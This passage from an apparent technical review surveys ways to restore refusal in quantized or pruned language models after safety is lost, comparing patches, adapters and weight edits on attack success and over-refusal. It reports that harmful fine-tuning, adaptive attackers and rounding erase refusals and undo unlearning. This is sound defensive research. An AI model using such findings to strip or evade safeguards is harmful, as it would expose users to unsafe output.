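Limiting drift from the compressed model should help too, since that model still answers most harmless requests, but the evidence is indirect. Xue and colleagues also trained the uncensored Llama-3 by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. When this training was combined with Alpaca, the model refused 6.7% of Koala queries and no math problems, compared with 57% and 96% after supervised training. It still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The two runs differed in more than the penalty, so measuring its effect would require a run without it. The direct weight edit by Zhang, He and colleagues made Llama-2 refuse harmless requests when the edit was too strong, so the size of the change clearly matters in at least one case.

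Stopping safety training early to limit changes to the model may not prevent over-refusal, which can appear early in training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of Qwen2.5-1.5B's safety training. That figure comes from a few representative prompts, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that further training of Qwen3-8B could reduce over-refusal while increasing compliance with harmful requests, though not steadily from one pass to the next. A model stopped early could therefore refuse many normal requests, and training it longer to fix this could make it comply with more harmful ones.

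Finding the best point to stop patching requires measuring both over-refusal and unsafe answers, ideally over several runs. In *Safety for Whom?*, two runs with different random seeds differed by up to 8 percentage points on XSTest over-refusal but by no more than 2.3 on unsafe answers to harmful prompts. A five-point difference between two patches on XSTest may therefore be due only to the random seed.

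A developer can also reduce wrongful refusals without changing the weights. *DDOR* (2026) describes a method that searches a wrongly refused prompt for the smallest fragment that causes the refusal, then has another model replace it with a safer phrase of the same meaning. A harmful request should stay harmful after this change, so the model should still refuse it. The search and rewriting take extra computation, which may be a problem on the small devices that compressed models usually run on.

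No study seems to have compared these remedies on the same compressed model. Trigger-matched examples have the best evidence so far, and they are easy to make from the patch's refusal data.

### A repair that refused two thirds of harmless prompts

To refuse the right requests, a model needs an internal signal that ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, and a well-placed threshold for refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) examined both in six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, rather than compression, had reduced the models' refusal rate on AdvBench requests from at least 91% to at most 6%.

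The researchers trained a simple classifier on the undamaged model's activations and applied it to the damaged model's. It still largely ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was between 0.75 and 0.995, depending on the model and layer. But the old threshold had become almost useless because the scores for both kinds of prompt had shifted past it. Its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%.

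Most of the surviving signal didn't come from safety training. Three base models without safety training reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their aligned versions. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 is too low for deciding what to refuse, because a threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts would also catch 37% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold can restore refusals without improving how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

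Lee and colleagues tried several repairs. They counted an answer as a refusal if it had a refusal phrase near the beginning and the original model assigned the text a reasonably high probability. The probability requirement excludes most gibberish.

| Repair | Model | Refusal of harmful prompts after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace all activations at one layer with the original model's | Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, OLMo-2-13B | 85–100% |
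| Restore only the main direction of that replacement | Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B | 0–35% |
| | OLMo-2-13B | 82–100% |
| Add the original refusal direction to the activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 37% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 98% |
| Remove the top two directions of the fine-tuning change | four models | 76–100% |
| Remove two random directions | four models | 0–26% |

The repaired Qwen model refused 98% of harmful prompts, nearly the original rate of 99%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original refused. Tests on harmful prompts alone would have missed this problem. The added direction had shifted the model's responses to nearly all prompts toward refusal. The same method recovered less than half of Llama's refusals, even at its best setting.

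Replacing all the activations worked on all three models, but it requires running the original model alongside the damaged one, and a device with room for both doesn't need a compressed model.

Removing the top two directions was the most precise of these repairs. For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, used singular value decomposition to split the difference into rank-one pieces, and discarded the two largest. Refusal of AdvBench requests returned to 94.0%, averaged over 12 runs on three models, compared with 95.5% originally. The repaired models refused only 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the originals refused 3.5%. On Llama, the repair was less effective after longer fine-tuning. When the training covered more of the weight matrices, the refusal rate after repair fell from 85% after one pass to 34% after eight.

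Another repair, modeled on a published method called Safe LoRA, computes the difference between an aligned model and its base version and keeps only the part of the fine-tuning change that fits this difference. At full strength, it reduced the change to 8–17% of its original size. To test whether the choice of direction mattered or whether any equally large reduction would have worked, the researchers built a matched control that shrank the change by the same amount but kept its direction.

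After two kinds of ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the projection restored refusal to 80% to 96%, while the control restored it to 28% to 78%, so the direction evidently mattered in those cases. After fine-tuning by attackers who had adapted to the top-two repair, both methods restored refusal to 92% to 98%, so shrinking alone could explain the projection's success here. Tests of a patch for a compressed model need a similar control, such as a random weight change of the same size.

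Attackers who knew how a defense worked could defeat both top-two removal and freezing layers during fine-tuning, leaving refusal rates at or near zero.

The most precise repair probably won't work on compressed models. The difference between a quantized model and its original is also known exactly, but rounding errors are usually spread over many directions. Removing two of those directions would leave most of the error, and storing the correction would take extra space.

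### Harmful requests unlike the training examples

Good results on one set of harmful prompts may not carry over to another. In the 12 runs where top-two removal brought AdvBench refusals to within 1.5 points of the original rate, the repaired models refused 81.3% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 88.2% originally, and 81.8% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 93.8%. This repair used no training prompts, so overfitting to them can't explain the gaps. Results from a trained patch may also fail to carry over because the patch overfits its training prompts, particularly if the test prompts come from the same collection.

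Q-resafe's tests with harmful training data have this weakness because Chen and colleagues took 10 to 100 harmful training examples from AdvBench and also measured attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench. They also used ten "indirectly harmful" examples, which contain no harmful request but train the model to obey absolutely. The table compares their 4-bit Q-resafe models with 16-bit models fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

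| Training data | Llama-2, 16-bit | Llama-2, Q-resafe | Gemma, 16-bit | Gemma, Q-resafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | – | 9.2% | – |
| 10 harmful examples | 50.0% | 13.5% | 42.3% | 10.4% |
| 50 harmful examples | 80.0% | 13.9% | 68.9% | 10.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.3% | 14.1% | 70.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 68.2% | 13.6% | 59.1% | 14.7% |

With Q-resafe, ASR stays between 10% and 15% in every row. That is close to Gemma's original rate, but Llama still answers far more harmful requests than it did originally. Using ten times as many harmful examples barely changed the ASR of either Q-resafe model, as one would expect if the harmful answers played little part in its training. The researchers tested the models in the last row with a system prompt demanding absolute obedience, so those rates may partly reflect the prompt.

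None of these rows shows how a patched model handles a kind of harm that the patch data left out. A developer could test this by removing one category, such as fraud or weapons, from the patch data and testing the patched model on it. If the repair works as well on that category as on the others, it has probably restored refusal in general. Each category needs a few hundred test prompts, because with 30 prompts even a 20-point difference could be due to chance.

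Testing in other languages is especially important for quantized models because Al Hakim and colleagues found losses in Arabic and Korean that did not show up in English tests. But Chen and colleagues tested Q-resafe on AdvBench and Dhoka and colleagues tested healing on XSTest, both of which are in English. A patch trained on English refusals could restore the English refusal rate without repairing the larger loss in Arabic.

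The little evidence on longer conversations comes from models damaged by fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested top-two removal with jailbreak templates that the original models had refused. The repair held in 12 of 13 combinations of model, template and seed, and the one failure was in a five-turn conversation. One failure isn't enough to show that long conversations are harder, but training a patch on single questions gives the model no examples of requests that become harmful gradually.

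Users may also fine-tune a patched model for their own purposes. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety in runs of 300 to 1,000 updates. Such runs are at least 30 times as long as a ten-update patch, and they might undo the patch's small weight changes.

Freezing some layers during the later fine-tuning offers limited protection. In one test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, five of them harmful, a mix that could arise by accident. Refusal fell to between 0% and 10% when every layer could change, but stayed between 74% and 92% when the first 18 of the 32 layers were frozen. The partly frozen model still learned its task. With 15 harmful examples, however, it refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests. Freezing also requires control over the fine-tuning, which a developer gives up by releasing the compressed weights.

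## Does a patch made for one compression setting work in another?

Nobody seems to have trained a safety patch for one compression setting and then tested it, unchanged, in another. Chen and colleagues have shown that Q-resafe works for several quantized formats, but they reran the training for each one. A patch that worked across settings would let a developer train once for all the compressed versions of a model.

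### Running the method again for each setting

Chen and colleagues applied Q-resafe to three formats from bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library. LLM.int8() stores most weights in 8 bits, while NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits but space their sixteen values differently.

| | LLM.int8() | NF4 | FP4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR, unpatched | 19.2% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| ASR with Q-resafe | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

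The paper doesn't name the model in this test. If it was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally answered 0.3% of the requests, the patches removed 74% to 84% of the added risk. A second test, on Llama, varied the number of bits.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-QAT, unpatched | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| QLoRA, unpatched | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
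| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

Q-resafe works less well on more heavily compressed models. Chen and colleagues don't specify which quantizer made the models it patched, but the share of the lost safety that it recovered fell from 96% at 4 bits to 85% at 2 bits if the quantizer was QLoRA, or from 91% to 67% if it was LLM-QAT. Some of the remaining 12.4% may be gibberish, though.

A patched 4-bit model has an attack success rate of 1.8% in one test and about 6% in the other, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict how well a patch will work.

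Each patch appears to come from a separate training run, since Q-resafe uses a particular quantized model to generate the rejected answers and choose which weights to change. Chen and colleagues call the method "method-agnostic", but this describes the procedure rather than a trained patch. They don't report applying a patch trained for NF4 to an FP4 model, which would have been a good test because the two formats share the same original weights and have the same number of values.

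### What a reused patch would have to correct

Suppose two compression settings introduce errors E₁ and E₂ into an original weight matrix W. A developer trains a patch P on the first compressed model, so its patched weights are W + E₁ + P. Adding the same patch to the second model gives W + E₂ + P.

If the patch exactly cancels the first error, P equals −E₁, and the second model uses W + E₂ − E₁, which includes both errors. The combined error can be large, as the five weights from the first quantization example show. They range from −0.50 to 0.70. At 3 bits there are only eight allowed values, so the step between them grows from 0.08 to 0.17.

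| Original weight | 4-bit error | 3-bit error | 3-bit error with the 4-bit patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.13 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| 0.04 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.31 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three errors change sign in this example, so the patch made for the other setting makes each of them worse. In a large matrix, only some of the errors would change sign.

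A low-rank patch can't cancel rounding errors individually, because they are spread over too many directions. It has to restore refusal more simply, for example by strengthening the refusal direction. Such a patch depends less on the particular errors, so it is more likely to work in another compression setting. But it would probably also make the uncompressed model refuse more, so the most reusable patches may be those that mainly add caution.

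Reuse also depends on whether the two settings do similar damage. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced most of the loss that plain 4-bit rounding caused in Qwen2.5-3B but almost none of the shift in Llama-3.2-3B, so one patch might serve both formats for Qwen but not for Llama. *Compressed but Compromised?* reports that removing 10% to 30% of the weights or quantizing to as few as 4 bits made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them less resistant. A patch trained on a heavily pruned model could therefore make a lightly pruned one, which has lost no resistance, refuse too much.

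A patch made for one pruned model may not fit another. Removing individual weights leaves every matrix the same size, so an adapter still attaches. Removing whole blocks also removes the matrices that some parts of the adapter attach to, and removing attention heads changes the matrix sizes.

### Keeping the patch as a separate adapter

A developer can ship the patch alongside the quantized weights as a higher-precision adapter. The device then adds the adapter's output to the quantized layer's output. No rounding affects the patch, and the developer can replace it without changing the model.

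The cost depends on the rank. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, each with four matrices of 4096 by 4096 and three of 4096 by 11,008. An adapter of rank r on all of them has

32 × r × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) ≈ 2.5 million × r

parameters. Chen and colleagues list 3.5 GB for their patched 4-bit Llama, which is a convenient size for comparison.

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size relative to 3.5 GB |
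| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 40 million | 0.08 GB | 2% |
| 128 | 320 million | 0.64 GB | 18% |
| 2048 | 5.1 billion | 10.2 GB | 292% |

The Q-resafe paper gives the method's rank as both 128 and 2048. At rank 2048, a separate 16-bit adapter would bring total memory to 13.7 GB, more than the 12.6 GB the paper lists for the uncompressed model. At rank 16, the adapter would add very little memory.

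The adapter also slows generation. On phones and laptops, reading the weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so an adapter that adds 18% to the memory could slow the model by about 18%. The extra small multiplications also add some overhead.

An adapter can behave differently on a full-precision model and on its quantized copy, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. So although an adapter file is easy to attach to every quantized version of a model, developers should test it on the version they will release.

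### Merging the patch into the low-bit weights

Merging avoids the extra memory and computation, but the merged weights must then be rounded, which can erase small updates. Suppose the weights in a group span a range of 0.15. At 4 bits, each weight can take one of 16 values, so the step between values is 0.15 / 15 = 0.01. If a weight already has one of these values and the patch adds 0.002, rounding returns it to its old value. Any update smaller than 0.005, half the step, is lost in the same way.

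At 8 bits, the step is 0.15 / 255 ≈ 0.00059. The update is 3.4 steps, which rounds to three, or about 0.0018.

A developer who still has the original weights can do better at 4 bits by adding the patch to them and quantizing again. The original weights lie between the allowed values, at roughly even distances. An update of 0.002 carries about one weight in five past the point where its rounding changes, and each of those weights moves by a full step of 0.01. The average change is

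0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.002,

which is exactly the intended update, though very unevenly distributed. For an update u and a step s, the standard deviation of the change is √(u(s − u)). Here that is 0.004, twice the update. Each output of a layer adds up thousands of weights, so much of this unevenness should average out. But with an update of 0.00002, the standard deviation is 22 times the update, and the patch may be lost in the noise.

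This route also suits a patch that the developer trained on the quantized model. With plain rounding, about four in five weights keep the rounded values they had during training. AWQ and GPTQ adapt their rounding to the weights and calibration data, so more values could change. Q-resafe addresses this problem during training by rounding its update after every step.

Nawal and colleagues, who merged patches trained on 4-bit copies into 16-bit weights, don't show how much that change of precision mattered.

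### Quantization can undo unlearning

The clearest evidence that rounding can reverse a small weight change comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular texts. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the four methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. In one case, knowledge of the novels rose from 13% of its original level to about 89%. At 8 bits, the models stayed close to their full-precision behavior, as expected from the finer rounding steps.

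Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to low learning rates and to training that protects other abilities. Three common unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or lower, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak of 0.0003. Unlearning therefore changes the weights so little that quantization rounds most of them to the same values as the original weights.

Like unlearning, a safety patch should change one behavior and leave the rest alone. The one-example repair also used a learning rate close to the unlearning range. Ordinary safety training usually survives 4-bit rounding, presumably because it changes the weights far more.

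A larger patch would survive rounding better but could do more harm. Zhang and colleagues tried higher learning rates and found that aggressive updates made the model less useful in general. They therefore updated only the modules most closely connected to the texts to be forgotten. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings. A safety patch designed to survive rounding would probably involve the same tradeoff.

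### One correction for several damaged models

Some corrections can be reused across models damaged by fine-tuning. They are useful analogies, but in each case the damaged models come from the same aligned model and differ in their fine-tuning data, not their compression setting.

Safe LoRA is the simplest of these to reuse. It projects a fine-tuning adapter onto the difference between an aligned model and its base version, so a developer needs to compute that difference only once. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes projecting the adapters of quantized models in this way. If the model's weights are W + E + BA, where W is the original weights, E the rounding error and BA the adapter, projecting BA leaves E unchanged, so the method could undo harm from fine-tuning a quantized model but not from the quantization itself.

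Safe LoRA also recovered little safety as a baseline in *Q-realign*. It reduced harmful answers from 37.3% to 30.5%, averaged over five levels of harmful training data. The Safe LoRA models in that comparison were not quantized.

A safety vector comes closer to a patch developers can reuse. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, which made it unsafe. They subtracted the unsafe model's weights from the original model's and called the difference a safety vector. Their method, RESTA, adds half of this vector to a fine-tuned model.

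RESTA was tested on models fine-tuned for five tasks: following instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, writing code, and solving math problems. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful questions.

| Type of fine-tuning | Before RESTA | After RESTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-rank adapter | 18.6% | 5.1% |
| All weights | 9.2% | 1.5% |

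Each row used one safety vector for all five tasks, so a correction can help models that it wasn't made for. But Bhardwaj and colleagues computed a separate vector for each type of fine-tuning and didn't report trying either vector on the other type. The models for all five tasks also started from the same aligned weights, and fine-tuning tends to push a model toward compliance, while rounding errors don't have a consistent direction like that.

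RESTA would be easy to try on quantized models. The vector from the adapter experiment is a low-rank change, which a developer could attach separately. The vector for all weights is as large as the uncompressed model, so the developer would have to merge it and accept the rounding.

### Moving only the refusal direction

A correction can be smaller still. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take only the refusal direction from an aligned model and strengthen it in fine-tuned versions. Their method, SPECTRA, changes a layer's output h to

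h + α (rᵀΠh) r,

where r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength. Π keeps the part of the output that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. AIRD, the earlier repair for pruned models, uses the same formula without Π.

Suppose the strength is 0.5 and a harmful and a harmless request each produce an output of 2 along r. AIRD adds 1 in both cases. If Π leaves 1.8 of the harmful request's output and 0.2 of the harmless one's, SPECTRA adds 0.9 for the harmful request and 0.1 for the harmless one.

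Before adding Π, the researchers tested which refusal direction to use and where to put it. They used an existing version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data. The fine-tuning had changed which layer the direction worked best in. Without a repair, adversarial suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests. The table shows the success rate after each repair.

| Source of the direction | Applied at the original's layer | Applied at the fine-tuned model's layer |
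| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 20% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 27% | 25% |

The original model's direction carried over well to the compressed models, but its best layer did not. SPECTRA therefore reuses only the direction. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the layer, the strength and the number of directions in Π for each model.

In the full test, SPECTRA reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes to 6% or less in three of five fine-tuned models. In the other two, both versions of Llama, the rate fell only from 66% to 43% and from 62% to 47%. The refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points, though few such instructions sound dangerous. Before the repair, four of the five models already answered at most 1% of plain harmful requests, so the experiment mostly measured resistance to attacks.

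Quantized models may be easier to patch with this method than fine-tuned ones, because Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization left the refusal direction in the same place and almost unchanged. Pruning usually moved it. AIRD, which also takes its direction from the original model, had uneven results on two pruned versions of Llama-2, so the same direction may not help every pruned model equally.

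### Before, after or during compression

Patching the original model before compression would be the easiest way to cover every setting with one patch. But the original hasn't lost any refusals, so extra safety training could only make it refuse more readily than necessary, in the hope that compression would remove only the excess. If compression removed less, users would get an overcautious model. That is a real possibility, since 4-bit rounding made Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B refuse more harmless prompts in the jailbreak style even without extra training.

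Patching after compression lets the training respond to the damage that compression caused. At Q-resafe's reported 1.2 GPU hours per run, patching ten compressed versions separately would take only 12 GPU hours. A shared patch would save most of that time, but the developer would still have to test all ten versions. The case for reusing a patch is therefore fairly weak for most releases.

*Q-realign* describes a repair during quantization, for models that have lost safety through fine-tuning. The researchers first train a linear classifier on each layer of the aligned original, to separate its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with a method that can learn how to scale each layer's inputs and where to cut off extreme weights. On harmless prompts, it learns settings that keep the layer's output the same. On harmful prompts, it minimizes

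log(1 + e^−z),

where z is the classifier's score and positive values mean harmful. A score of −2 gives a loss of 2.13 and a score of 2 gives 0.13, so the quantizer learns to move these activations back to the harmful side. This takes 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples, and about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca data of which 10% was harmful. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%.

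| Model | Harmful answers | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Repaired, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| Repaired, 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6% | 45.4% |
| Repaired, 4-bit weights and activations | 2.9% | 28.4% |

The researchers acknowledge that the last row looks safest only because the model no longer writes coherently. The two middle rows show a real repair, though it is somewhat weaker with 4-bit weights.

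The classifiers depend only on the aligned original, so the researchers could reuse them for versions fine-tuned on other data. But they learned the scaling and cutoffs again for each bit-width, so developers have to rerun this method too. The repair needs no adapter, and no later rounding can erase it, but it can't be separated from the quantized weights and moved to another format. The same procedure might help an aligned model that has lost refusals only through rounding, but the published tests don't cover that case or measure over-refusal.

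### A test across settings

A direct test would need one aligned model in about five settings: the 16-bit original, 4-bit AWQ, 4-bit GPTQ, 3-bit GPTQ, and a version with half its weights removed by Wanda. Researchers would train a patch for each setting on the same refusals and helpful answers, with the same number of updates, then test every patch in every setting. Q-resafe's preference pairs wouldn't work for the 16-bit model, because both answers in each pair would come from the same model. With three random seeds, the experiment would take 15 training runs and 75 tests, plus five tests without a patch.

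The unpatched tests are essential because a setting may have lost no refusals, or even gained some. Where the loss is clear, the researchers can calculate how much of the benefit carries over:

transfer = (refusal with the borrowed patch − refusal without a patch) / (refusal with the setting's own patch − refusal without a patch).

For example, an unpatched 3-bit model might refuse 80% of harmful requests. If its own patch raises this to 95% and the 4-bit patch raises it to 92%, the gains are 15 and 12 percentage points, so the transfer ratio is 12 / 15 = 0.8. This ratio becomes unreliable when a setting's own patch adds only a few points.

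A patch that made every model refuse everything would also have a high ratio, so each test needs harmless prompts as well, including the safe prompts of XSTest. If the 16-bit column shows that patches from all the compressed versions also make the original refuse more, they probably work by adding general caution. If they don't change the original's behavior and work only in their own setting, they are correcting particular errors, and developers will have to train one for each version. If they transfer between AWQ and GPTQ but not to the pruned model, developers could probably share one among similar formats.

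The patches should stay separate from the weights in this first round so that rounding doesn't affect the comparison. The researchers could then merge the patches that transferred well and repeat the tests. If each test uses 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts with 200-token answers, the first 80 tests would take a little over three GPU hours at 2,000 tokens per second.
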